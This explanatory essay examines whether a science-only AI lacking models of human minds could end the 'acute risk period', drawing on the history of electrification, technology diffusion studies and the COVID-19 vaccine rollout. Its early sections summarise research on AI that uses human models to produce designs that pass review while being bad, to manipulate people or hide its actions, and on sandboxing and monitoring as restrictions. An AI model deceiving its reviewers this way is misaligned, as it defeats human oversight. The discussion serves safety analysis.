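# The adoption gap between technical breakthroughs and changed outcomes

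## What is the argument, and who made it?

The adoption gap is the distance, in time and in reach, between a working technical result and the change it could produce in the world. In medicine, for example, a research group may show in a controlled study that its AI program diagnoses a disease as accurately as a doctor. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), such systems often need another three to five years before hospitals use them widely, because regulatory approval, integration into clinical work and physician training take time. Adoption has been faster in other fields, such as software, where developers took up AI coding assistants within one to four years of release. Experts disagree about whether the slower sectors will catch up soon or lag for a long time.

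The gap is part of an argument in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe. Some researchers want a powerful AI that works only on science, engineering and mathematics and knows as little as possible about human minds. Its ignorance of people might make it much safer, but might also leave its owners with excellent designs that nobody tests, licenses, builds or buys. The plan would then fail at its main purpose, which is to change the world before anyone builds a worse AI.

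### Why leave human minds out?

A human model is an AI's internal representation of how people think, what they want and how they react. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley) set out the case for doing without such models. They distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting it. A human model captures a procedure of this kind, such as approval, which works with limited information and time. Their example is a machine-learning model that predicts with high accuracy whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome. Much safety research relies on models like this, because human values are hard to write down and an AI could learn about them from what people say and do.

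The trouble starts when people have to check the AI's work. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine a city that asks an AI to design its mass transit system. The engineers do not fully trust the AI, so they run it in a sandbox (a closed test environment) on data from a made-up city, then on more outlandish data to see whether it still works. The designs look reasonable and come with metrics and supporting arguments, but the city still has to decide whether to build one.

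Kumar and Garrabrant argue that whether a design that looks good is actually good depends heavily on whether the AI has a model of humans. An AI that knows about transit but nothing about reviewers can, roughly speaking, make a design look good only by producing a good one. An AI with an accurate model of humans can also produce whatever reviewers tend to approve of. If a convincing bad design is easier to produce than a good one, there is reason to expect the AI to produce the bad one.

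Suppose half of all candidate designs are good and the good ones always pass inspection. If one bad design in ten also passes, a design that has passed has about a 91 per cent chance of being good. If the AI knows what impresses inspectors, and eight bad designs in ten pass, that chance drops to about 56 per cent. The inspectors have done the same work in both cases, but in the second their verdict has lost most of its value as evidence. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that a human model raises the mutual information (a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another) between the AI's outputs and the human judgement that is supposed to audit them, which makes the audit less independent. They compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the material, and whose score becomes a worse measure of their knowledge as it rises.

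Kumar and Garrabrant concede that removing human models does not completely remove this problem. When reviewers reject a flawed design, engineers adjust the system and try again, and over many rounds this favours systems whose flaws reviewers miss. But that pressure acts only once per round of debugging, far less often than it does inside an AI that optimises against a human model.

The same reasoning applies to anything an AI might do against its operators' wishes, such as breaking into a secured system or hiding its actions. A good psychological model makes these things much easier, because the AI can use it to predict what mistakes people will make and which loopholes they will overlook. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", they write, meaning that a small change could turn a system that models people into one that manipulates them. Ordinary bugs matter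 more for the same reason. A programmer who gets the sign of an objective wrong does less damage if the objective concerns puzzles than if it concerns what people value.

Kumar and Garrabrant do not call any of this decisive. They also admit that a clean separation is hard to achieve, since even an impersonal task reflects the people who set it. It is difficult, for example, to specify a transit system without saying something about its passengers.

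### STEM AI and the behaviorist genie

Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, turned the idea into a training proposal called STEM AI in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics. They would use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting what a neural network computes, to make sure the model is not modelling anything outside its sandbox. A more descriptive name is science-only AI, meaning an AI that developers train for science, engineering and mathematics and keep from modelling human minds.

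Hubinger cited Kumar and Garrabrant for the benefit that such a model could not trick people nearly as much as one with complex models of human behaviour. He did not think the sandbox alone made it safe. He expected the best such systems, in the limit of capability, to acquire goals that conflict with those of humans. A model that never considers anything outside its sandbox could also create other models that do. He suggested either preventing the model from running any internal search for ways to reach a goal or ensuring that such a search never looks beyond the immediate task. He hoped that the absence of human models would make either condition easier to enforce. He considered the system's limited range of uses one of its biggest drawbacks.

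Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, had already described a closely related idea on Arbital, a wiki he used for essays on AI alignment. He used "genie" to mean an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user. The genie in his Arbital page *Behaviorist genie* understands material objects and technology extremely well, but its designers have kept it from modelling minds in more detail than some approved class of models allows. The page's revision history, hosted on the discussion site LessWrong, shows that he first called it a "Butlerian genie", after the commandment in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* against machines in the likeness of a human mind, and later a "mindblind genie". The final name refers to the behaviourist psychologists of B. F. Skinner's day, who avoided discussing what goes on inside people's heads.

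Yudkowsky's list of dangers overlaps with the later one. It includes deceiving and manipulating the programmers, self-improvement, modelling distant, hostile superintelligences, and "mindcrime", the possibility that a sufficiently detailed model of a person would itself be sentient and could suffer. Hubinger restricts what the model trains on and then inspects it, whereas Yudkowsky restricts what kind of model of minds the AI may form. Yudkowsky's restriction still allows a crude picture of people, perhaps enough to understand an instruction.

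Enforcing such a rule would be laborious. The designers would need to reliably detect whenever the AI tried to model a human, including when it modelled something that humans had partly shaped. If human monitors had to approve each new subject by hand, an AI that proposed one per second would overwhelm them. Even a successful restriction would leave most of the general problem of building a safe genie unsolved. Arbital describes the restriction as "very severe", since it blocks obvious ways to get the AI to help with alignment research.

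Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thought the concept improbable enough to set aside. In a comment preserved on the Arbital page, he said it would be shocking if people accepted such a massive loss of efficacy for the sake of safety. He also doubted that the restriction made the problem much easier. In his view, an AI that becomes dangerous when it starts thinking about people has something deeply wrong with it that will probably cause harm one way or another.

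### What the AI is supposed to accomplish

The case for so severe a restriction depends on a particular picture of the coming decades. The acute risk period is the time during which someone could build AI that destroys or permanently disempowers humanity and nothing reliably prevents it. LessWrong's *Acute Risk Period* defines the term more broadly to include any means of destroying civilisation, such as nuclear war, but the debate over science-only AI is about the risk from AI.

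MIRI (2017) used the term in a fundraising appeal that reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. It argued that humanity would need a stable period to work out what such a future looks like, because decisions made under severe time pressure would probably be catastrophic. The acute risk period would have to end first, and MIRI expected that ending it would take some risk-mitigating technology. MIRI thought the most likely way to get that technology in time was for a careful project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broad human-level ability or better, and direct it at specific tasks. The project would automate "a reasonably small set of concrete science and engineering tasks" that would be enough to end the acute risk period. It would give its AI only the capabilities those tasks demand, since every extra capability makes the system harder to align. MIRI did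 not propose a science-only AI in that appeal. But if the necessary tasks are a short list of science and engineering problems, it seems the project might leave out skill with people.

MIRI has since changed its priorities. It once looked to a technology for rescue, but MIRI (2025) dates the end of its mainly technical period to about 2022. Its 2024 communications strategy aims to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, which MIRI calls the most viable path. It now spends its effort on persuasion, which a science-only AI could not do. But its stated reason is that only a shutdown will stop misaligned AI from destroying humanity. This judgement about alignment and the time available is not evidence that good technical results fail to reach the world.

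An action that ends the acute risk period would be a pivotal act. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines this as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later, and calls the term "guarded", meaning that people should resist stretching it. Yudkowsky worried about a kind of bait and switch, in which a funder who fears human extinction offers grants for AI safety, and researchers are tempted to write papers on unemployed truck drivers because they know they can finish them. If challenged on relevance, the researchers can argue that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries race to build AI. Each step may be defensible, but the paper is still one small input among thousands.

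To show where the line falls, he describes dealing through a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, the red ones good and the black ones fatal. A card that shifts the remaining aces from 10 to 90 per cent red is pivotal. One that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent is highly desirable but not pivotal, because the game goes on much as before.

The narrow definition excludes much of what a science-only AI might do best. Arbital lists curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis as events that don't qualify. It also considers an AI confined so tightly that it can only output machine-checked proofs of theorems chosen in advance. This AI could advance mathematics, which may help alignment research, but there is no obvious way to save the world by learning that particular theorems are provable. Yudkowsky did think a behaviorist genie could do something pivotal,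 for instance by building the equipment to scan and run the brains of human researchers. In the adoption argument, vaccines and cancer drugs are therefore evidence about how technical results reach the world, not candidates for ending the risk period.

### From a solved problem to a changed outcome

Kumar and Garrabrant raised the difficulty themselves, under the heading "Usefulness". They imagined that someone had solved a well-specified task that has nothing to do with people, such as theorem proving or atomically precise manufacturing (building objects with every atom in its intended place), and asked, "Then how do we leverage this solution to produce a good (or better) future?" They had no ready answer. Giving everyone, or a few people, access to a superintelligent system that does not encode their values does not obviously lead to a future that realises those values.

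Their question is partly about direction, or who would turn a vague human purpose into a precise task without human models. The adoption argument addresses the other part, delivery. Even when the task is right and the solution is correct, there are five stages between an idea and a changed outcome.

Design ends with a specification that should work, such as the molecular sequence for a vaccine. Testing shows whether it does. In a vaccine trial, for example, researchers give the vaccine to volunteers and count how many fall ill. Approval is permission from a body that can refuse it, such as a licence from a drug regulator. Scale-up covers manufacturing and financing. A company with an approved reactor design still has to borrow the money and find suppliers who can make the parts. Uptake is actual use, and it fails when, for example, a hospital never installs a security fix that its software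 vendor released months ago.

How much each stage matters varies greatly between fields. A mathematical proof needs no licence, and a computer can check one written in a suitable formal language. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that formal and theoretical disciplines may speed up first under AI, while gains in other sciences will depend on how well they remove "validation bottlenecks", the slow physical experiments needed to get from a hypothesis to a result. In the short term, it sees a role there for human experts, whose tacit laboratory knowledge helps them prune an AI scientist's proposals. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025), by two authors at the AI company Hugging Face, makes the related argument that the benefits of AI for science depend less on more autonomous models than on the social and technical systems in which scientists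 use them. Both papers place much of the difficulty outside the model, though neither is about catastrophe.

Written out in steps, the adoption argument has four premises:

1. Ending the acute risk period requires changed outcomes in the world. A correct design or proof is not enough.
2. A technical result changes outcomes only by way of the five stages: design, testing, approval, scale-up and uptake.
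3. Several of those stages depend on dealing with people, among them trial volunteers, regulators, lenders and users.
4. A science-only AI cannot help with dealing with people, because it has no human models.

It follows that a science-only AI cannot end the acute risk period alone. Advocates of such an AI could accept this, since nobody expects it to work without human operators, and people recruited volunteers and argued with regulators long before they had AI to help. The stronger conclusion, that such an AI would not end the period even with help, requires the further assumption that neither the people around it nor a second AI that understands people could get a result through the remaining stages before someone builds a dangerous system.

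The second and third premises are empirical. The long record of vaccines, drugs, software and reactors shows where results get stuck and for how long, and it can show how much of the delay comes from people and how much from physics or biology. The first premise is strategic. Its strength depends on which action would end the risk period and who would carry it out, because a device that one group runs in its own laboratory requires far less cooperation than a fix that every computer owner must install. The fourth premise is partly empirical and partly strategic. Whether an AI without human models can negotiate with a regulator is a question about capability. But an AI can also help indirectly, by designing a product that needs less negotiation, and how much that matters depends on the plan the product serves. The assumption about speed is also mixed, because it compares the measured length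 of the stages with a forecast of when someone will build dangerous AI.

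## How long do inventions take to change an economy?

Economic historians have studied in detail how slowly American factories switched from steam engines to electric motors. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, meaning that most of the economy can use it but needs to make complementary changes to benefit. According to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. Motors did not make up half of factories' capacity for driving machinery until about 1919.

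In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) used this history to explain why the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, as the economist Robert Solow had remarked in 1987. David replied that an observer in 1900 might well have said the same about dynamos, the machines that generate electricity. In 1899 only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors made up less than 5 per cent of the capacity for driving factory machinery. Both shares took roughly another two decades to reach 50 per cent.

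The figures that Devine compiled for American manufacturing show that the motors came well before most of the gains:

| Year | Electric motors' share of capacity for driving machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146.2 | 69.9 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 166.5 | 59.4 |
| 1919 | over 53% | 186.6 | 48.9 |
| 1929 | about 78% | 321.5 | 74.5 |

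The motors' share more than doubled between 1909 and 1919, but output per hour rose by only 12 per cent in that decade, and then by 72 per cent in the next.

### New motors in old factories

A steam-powered factory usually had one engine, which turned long shafts under the ceiling. Belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafting. The whole system turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop all the machines in a room.

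Early buyers of large motors usually put them where the engine had been and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. This made sense because the owners wanted a way to bring in power from a dam upriver and weren't trying to reorganise the weaving.

Other factories went further and gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. With this "group drive", a department could switch off its motor when it had no work, and coal use typically fell by 20 to 25 per cent. But energy for power was only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so saving a quarter of it lowered total costs by less than 1 per cent.

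The large gains came from "unit drive", in which every machine has its own motor. Owners could arrange machines in the order the work passed between them. Without shafts overhead, cranes could reach any part of the floor, and there was room for better lighting. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20 or 30 per cent, or more, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The manufacturers were enthusiasts describing their own factories to other engineers, so the typical gain may have been smaller.

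Engineers were discussing unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, in the 1890s, but it became the most common arrangement only after the First World War. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the delay to steam-era factories that still worked and were unprofitable to replace. In the 1920s, when the investment climate was good, firms built new plants and could design them around unit drive. These plants could have a single storey and lighter walls because nothing heavy hung from the structure, and materials moved through them faster.

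Machine tools and the electricity supply also had to change. Machine tools came with pulleys for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 per cent of their products to unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Unit drive could take five to seven times as much motor capacity as driving the same machines as a group, because each motor had to be powerful enough for its machine's heaviest load. Electricity also had to become cheap and widely available. In 1909 manufacturers still generated the power for 64 per cent of their motor capacity themselves. Ten years later utilities supplied 57 per cent, helped by large steam turbines. David and Wright point out that political changes also helped utilities, by freeing them from town governments and making it easier to raise capital.

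Some of the delay occurred because people didn't fully understand what they were buying. Salesmen had promised savings on coal, and customers discovered the other benefits afterwards. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as the old system. Yet a General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive for many purposes in 1926.

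Electrification explains only part of the boom that followed. Total factor productivity in manufacturing, which is output relative to the labour and capital used, had grown by less than 1 per cent a year for some three decades. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5 per cent a year. David and Wright found that growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests shared causes. They identify two: electrification was reaching its final phase, and labour was becoming more expensive. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and the real hourly wage of industrial workers after 1920 was 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers stayed longer. The new factories might have raised productivity less in a country where labour had remained cheap.

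### Arriving in a country and spreading through it

Electrification is a single case, and perhaps an unusually slow one. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It estimates that the average adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, was 45 years.

They infer the date of arrival from how use grows afterwards. Leaving out the effect of national income, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, write the growth curve roughly as follows:

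log(use) = a + b·t + c·log(t − τ − D)

Here t is the calendar year, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag, so t − τ − D is the number of years since the technology arrived. The constant a sets the overall level of use, and b adds a steady trend. The last term grows quickly at first, then more slowly. Ten years after arrival, it grows five times as fast as it does after fifty. If a country's use of steamships is still climbing steeply in 1950, the ships probably arrived late, and if the curve has flattened, they arrived early.

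For steam and motor merchant ships, the method gives arrival dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788, so even the United States had a lag of 25 years. In the working version of the study, Comin and Hobijn (2008), the average lag across all technologies is 47 years and the median is 35, because some very long lags pull up the average. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years.

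Countries have been adopting new technologies with shorter and shorter lags for a long time. On average, the lag between invention and adoption was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later. Comin and Hobijn found almost the same trend before and after 1950, so computers did not start it.

The estimates are rough. For almost a third of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology, they absurdly placed a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention, and the analysis excludes these cases. The sample also includes only major technologies that eventually succeeded, so the 45-year average adoption lag can't be used to estimate how many inventions fail.

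Fink and colleagues extended the data to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. The telephone took 51 years, the internet 6 and the 4G mobile network 2. The 4G figure is based on how many people live within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. Since 4G dates from 2009 and the data end in 2023, they also could not show a lag of more than 14 years. But neither limitation explains the shorter lags of technologies from the early twentieth century.

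A technology may remain rare in a country after it arrives. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, distinguished when a technology arrives from how intensively it is used, which is roughly how much of it a country uses for its level of income. Across 25 technologies and 139 countries, poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon new technologies arrive but falling further behind in how much they use them. On average, use outside the West was about 47 per cent of the Western level.

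Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that in non-Western countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put trends in how soon countries adopted technologies and how widely they used them into a model of economic growth, those trends alone produced about three-quarters of the increase. Late adoption explained much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and limited use explained it in the twentieth. A country can therefore catch up in how soon it adopts new technologies while falling further behind in how widely it uses them.

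### Why productivity may fall first

While a firm is reorganising, it can look less productive than a competitor that changes nothing. A general-purpose technology requires firms to invest in new procedures, training and ways of organising work, and official statistics omit much of this investment. They count the hours employees spend on it as an input but do not count the new procedures as an output, so measured productivity falls. Later the procedures help to produce more goods, and measured productivity rises faster than actual productivity because the statistics left out the earlier investment. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this fall and later rise the productivity J-curve.

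Suppose 100 workers make 1,000 chairs a week. The owner takes ten of them off production for a year to redesign the factory, and the other 90 make 900 chairs a week. The statistics show the same amount of labour and 10 per cent less output. When all 100 return to the redesigned factory, they make 1,200 chairs a week, and productivity appears to jump by a third with no recorded investment to explain it.

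Electrification fits the J-curve only in part. Output per unit of capital in American manufacturing fell until 1919 and then recovered, but it was already falling in the 1880s, when factories had very few electric motors. The J-curve is also easier to recognise afterwards than at the time. A firm that spends a year on a useless reorganisation will show the same initial fall in productivity, and no one can tell from its statistics whether a recovery is coming.

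### How far has AI spread?

Individual workers have taken up AI much faster than factories took up motors. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 40 per cent of US employees said they used AI at work, up from 20 per cent in 2023. According to the report, the internet took around five years to reach the level of adoption that AI reached in two. People could start quickly because AI runs on the devices and networks they already have, and they only need to type or speak.

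The Taftville mill could also install its basement motor quickly, because the rest of the building stayed the same. The 40 per cent includes everyone who reports using AI at work, from employees who occasionally ask it to tidy up an email to those who have it do most of their job.

An AI model needs the right information about a firm to do complex work, and Appel and colleagues suggest that some companies will have to modernise their data and reorganise at considerable cost before they can provide it. Their study for Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, looked at customers who connect their own software directly to those models. In 77 per cent of the business uses, the AI mostly completed tasks instead of collaborating on them. Price seemed to matter less than what the models could do. Anthropic sells these models, and its data cover only its own customers. Most of them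 are early adopters, so other firms may find the change harder.

Use also varies greatly between countries. Per working-age person, Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as the world average, while India used it about a quarter as much as the average and Nigeria a fifth as much. This looks like the pattern Comin and Mestieri found for older technologies, which reached poorer countries early but were used less there. However, Claude is one company's product and an imperfect measure of AI use as a whole.

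Even in software, where adoption has been quick, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI led to a large increase in coding activity but a far smaller increase in software releases. One plausible reason is that somebody still has to decide what to build, review the code and take responsibility for releasing it, and faster coding does little to speed up those steps.

AI researchers seem to expect a long delay between capability and use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2023 survey in which the median forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to deploy the machines, it was 2116. These dates are shaky, because changing the wording of a question can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years, and the forecast for full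 automation was 48 years earlier than in the previous survey. Even so, the respondents did not think that economic change would follow automatically once the technology worked.

### Can AI speed up its own adoption?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the general case for a slow transition in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between better AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and the adoption of those products. Progress in methods can be very fast without speeding up adoption much, because people, companies and institutions have to change how they work. People and institutions also have good reasons to move cautiously where mistakes can kill, as in medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did.

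It is hard to tell from studying AI models whether electricity is the right comparison. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes over AI's future impact rest largely on differing beliefs about how technology changes history. One point of difference is whether the past is a guide to a technology that can do intellectual work. A sufficiently capable AI might study a factory and propose a better layout, which an electric motor could not do.

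Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with a version of this reply. In the past, skilled workers figured out how to use a new technology in unfamiliar settings. If AI can do this work, it may speed up its own diffusion. For example, an AI could go through a company's records, work out how orders are actually processed, rewrite the software and train the staff. This would reduce much of the spending that produces the J-curve and shorten the wait for the gains.

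Even if true, this would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's position. An AI can prepare a hospital's new procedures in an afternoon, but the hospital still has to decide whether to trust them, and its insurers and regulators may want evidence that takes months to collect. The reply is more convincing for new firms, which can organise themselves around AI from the first day but still need customers and lenders.

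In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company did for motors much of what Korinek suggests AI could do for itself. It offered to lend motors to manufacturers and to do the engineering and installation for free. Sarah Sheridan, who ran its sales department, used engineers to help sell the service. According to Devine, the utilities had less success with firms that already generated their own electricity, since few owners wanted to write off working equipment.

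A science-only AI could have chosen the right motor for each machine, and perhaps the best floor plan. It would have been much less useful for finding out what a foreman knew but had never written down, or convincing an owner to give up a steam engine that still ran. Those tasks require modeling people. An AI that removes its own adoption bottlenecks is therefore largely a human-facing AI, so the reply does not apply to a science-only AI.

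People can still do this part of the work, as Sheridan did, but their usual pace may be too slow for a plan that depends on changing a whole economy. Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters, including the heads of leading AI laboratories, expect artificial general intelligence within one to four years, whereas American factories took about twenty years to go from under 5 per cent electric drive to just over half.

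The wait is much shorter for a plan that needs only a few new facilities. When the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Middletown, Connecticut, in 1897, it put its workshops in six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to power with belts from a central shaft. The company could use electric power this way more than twenty years before most of American industry ran on electricity because it had no old factory on the site to protect and did not need other companies to change theirs.

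## How much of the delay can better design remove?

Design is the stage where a science-only AI would help most. The time saved depends on how long design takes without it. If a product takes ten years to reach its users and three of those years are spent on design, an AI that designs it in an afternoon still leaves seven years of testing, approval, scale-up and uptake, so the product arrives only about 1.4 times as fast.

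More generally, if design takes a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here 1 − f is the part of the work that takes as long as before, and f/s is the design time that remains. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in 1967 that extra processors do little to speed up the parts of a program that have to run one step at a time.

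| Design's share of total time (f) | Design twice as fast | Design ten times as fast | Instant design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10.00 |

When f is 30 per cent, making design ten times faster already achieves most of the possible gain, and speeding it up further adds almost nothing. But the formula only holds if the stages happen one after another and the later ones take as long as before. The COVID-19 vaccines are a good test of both conditions.

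### Moderna's 342 days

Moderna, a US biotechnology company, worked with the US National Institutes of Health to develop one of the first two mRNA vaccines against COVID-19. An mRNA vaccine contains genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make a protein of the virus, so that the immune system can learn to recognise it. Once the method works, designing a new vaccine mostly means choosing a new genetic sequence.

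Moderna (2020) gives the dates up to the first shipment, and *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines*, a position paper by German and Austrian allergy societies, gives the start of each trial phase. Together with the date of authorisation, they divide the year as follows:

| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design, from published virus sequence to final vaccine sequence | 11–13 January | 2 |
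| Making, checking and shipping the first batch | 13 January – 24 February | 42 |
| Preparing the first trial | 24 February – 16 March | 21 |
| Early trials of safety and dose | 16 March – 27 July | 133 |
| Large trial, up to the main count of cases | 27 July – 21 November | 117 |
| Analysis, review and emergency authorisation | 21 November – 18 December | 27 |

Design took 2 of the 342 days, so f was about 0.006. An AI that produced the sequence instantly would have brought the vaccine forward by 2 days.

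The early trials took longest. According to Moderna's slides, the company needed three things before the large trial could start: safety and antibody results from the first volunteers after their second dose, a safety report from the next group, and evidence that the vaccine protected animals without making the disease worse. Volunteers received their doses 28 days apart, so the first of these alone took more than a month.

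Moderna and its funders saved time mainly by overlapping the stages. The large trial began while the second phase was still running. CEPI, a foundation that finances vaccines against epidemics, paid for the first batches before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, and the US government ordered doses months before the results. Much of that money would have been wasted if the vaccine had failed.

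### Waiting for people to fall ill

The large trial had 30,420 volunteers at 99 American centres. Half received the vaccine and half a placebo, an injection with no active ingredient. The researchers had to wait for volunteers to catch COVID-19 in everyday life because they did not deliberately infect anyone. *nSARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19 Pandemic* reports 185 symptomatic cases in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group. Since the groups were about the same size, the vaccine's efficacy (the share of cases it prevented) was roughly 1 − 11/185, or 94 per cent. The uncertainty range was 89.3 to 96.8 per cent.

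Only about 1.2 per cent of the placebo group had developed Covid-19 by then. If the researchers had stopped after six cases, five of them in the placebo group, they would have learned very little, because a useless vaccine would do at least that well by luck about one time in nine. Pfizer and BioNTech, who made the other mRNA vaccine, had a similar number of cases. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* reports 162 in their placebo group and 8 in their vaccine group, out of about 44,000 participants.

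Faster design doesn't make a virus spread faster, so a trial still has to wait for enough participants to catch it. A company can shorten that wait by recruiting more people or running the trial where infections are rising. Twice as many volunteers should roughly halve the wait for a given number of cases, but somebody has to find them and pay for them.

The US Food and Drug Administration required a median of two months' follow-up after vaccination before a company could request emergency authorisation, as Healio's *COVID-19 vaccine developed by Moderna, NIH gets FDA review date* (2020) reported. Side effects take time to appear, however many people are in the trial.

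### What a year of vaccination changed

The first person outside a trial received a COVID-19 vaccine on 8 December 2020. A year later, about 56 per cent of the world's population had received at least one dose. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated how many deaths vaccination prevented that year in 185 countries and territories. They fitted a model of the epidemic to each country's deaths, then ran it again without vaccines. Their estimate was 14.4 million using officially reported COVID-19 deaths and 19.8 million using excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in a normal year), which include unrecorded COVID-19 deaths.

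John Ioannidis of Stanford University and colleagues estimated a much smaller number of deaths averted, about 2.5 million up to October 2024, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million, according to HealthDay's *Study estimates COVID-19 vaccinations prevented more than 2.5 million deaths* (2025). Their estimate covers almost four years, compared with only one year for Watson and colleagues.

Most of the disagreement is about what would have happened without vaccines. Watson and colleagues assumed that the virus would have spread as easily as it did in reality, apart from the effects of immunity. But many countries lifted restrictions because their people were vaccinated, and in the model they lift them even without vaccines, so deaths rise sharply. Real governments would probably have kept some restrictions, and frightened people would have stayed at home, so the model may overestimate how many lives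 vaccines saved. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend heavily on this assumption.

Ioannidis and colleagues instead multiplied the number of vaccinated people by their chances of infection and death and by the protection the vaccine gave. They assumed that only 20 per cent of vaccinated people would otherwise have caught the virus before the Omicron variant arrived in late 2021. They also used lower death rates and did not count the protection that reduced transmission gives other people. These assumptions may understate the vaccines' benefit. CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months* describes a study of 141 countries that found almost as many lives saved in eight months as Ioannidis and colleagues found in nearly four years. The true number is very uncertain, but even the lowest estimate is over a million.

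### Doses that never arrived, and doses that people refused

By December 2021, 69 per cent of people in high-income countries were fully vaccinated, compared with under 4 per cent in low-income countries. Based on Watson and colleagues' excess-death estimates, vaccination prevented 24 times as many deaths per person in high-income countries as in low-income ones. The difference per dose was less than twofold, so most of the gap arose because few people in low-income countries received the vaccines.

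COVAX, an international scheme for sharing vaccines, aimed to cover 20 per cent of people in poorer countries by the end of 2021. Watson and colleagues estimate that missing this target led to about 157,000 deaths, and that missing the World Health Organization's 40 per cent target led to about 599,000. Richer countries had secured a larger share of the supply, some companies did not deliver the doses they owed COVAX, and some doses arrived close to their expiry dates. In the study that CIDRAP describes, sharing doses equitably would have raised lives saved from 2.4 million to 3.03 million.

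The harm from refusing a vaccine is harder to measure, because people who refuse differ in other ways from people who accept. *Efficacy of Messenger RNA–1273 Against Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 Acquisition* compares three groups of young adults. The rate of symptomatic COVID-19 was 4.5 cases per 100 people per year after two doses of Moderna's vaccine, 18.5 in a randomly chosen group that had not yet received it, and 53.8 among people who had declined it. These rates are based on only 4, 14 and 27 cases. Still, the people who declined fell ill almost three times as often as the other unvaccinated group, perhaps because they took fewer precautions. Comparing them directly with the vaccinated group would therefore greatly exaggerate the vaccine's effect.

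Refusal can cancel out an improvement in design. A vaccine with 94 per cent efficacy directly prevents about 56 per cent of cases if 60 per cent of people accept it, while one with 75 per cent efficacy prevents about 68 per cent if 90 per cent accept it. A science-only AI might win over some people by designing a vaccine that has milder side effects or doesn't need an injection, but it could do much less about people who distrust whoever is offering the vaccine.

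### The years before the two days

Measuring the vaccine's development time from January 2020 is somewhat misleading, because the two-day design used parts that other scientists had spent years developing. The vaccine targets the spike protein, which changes shape as the virus uses it to enter cells. Two small changes hold the protein in its earlier shape, which produces a much better immune response. *mRNA vaccines against viral pathogens* traces these changes to research on MERS, a related disease. Earlier work also produced chemically modified RNA, which provokes less of a reaction from the body's defences, and the tiny fat particles that protect it on its way into cells. *Progress and Prospects on Vaccine Development against SARS-CoV-2*, a review from early 2020, describes two decades of renewed research on mRNA vaccines, none of which had yet reached the market.

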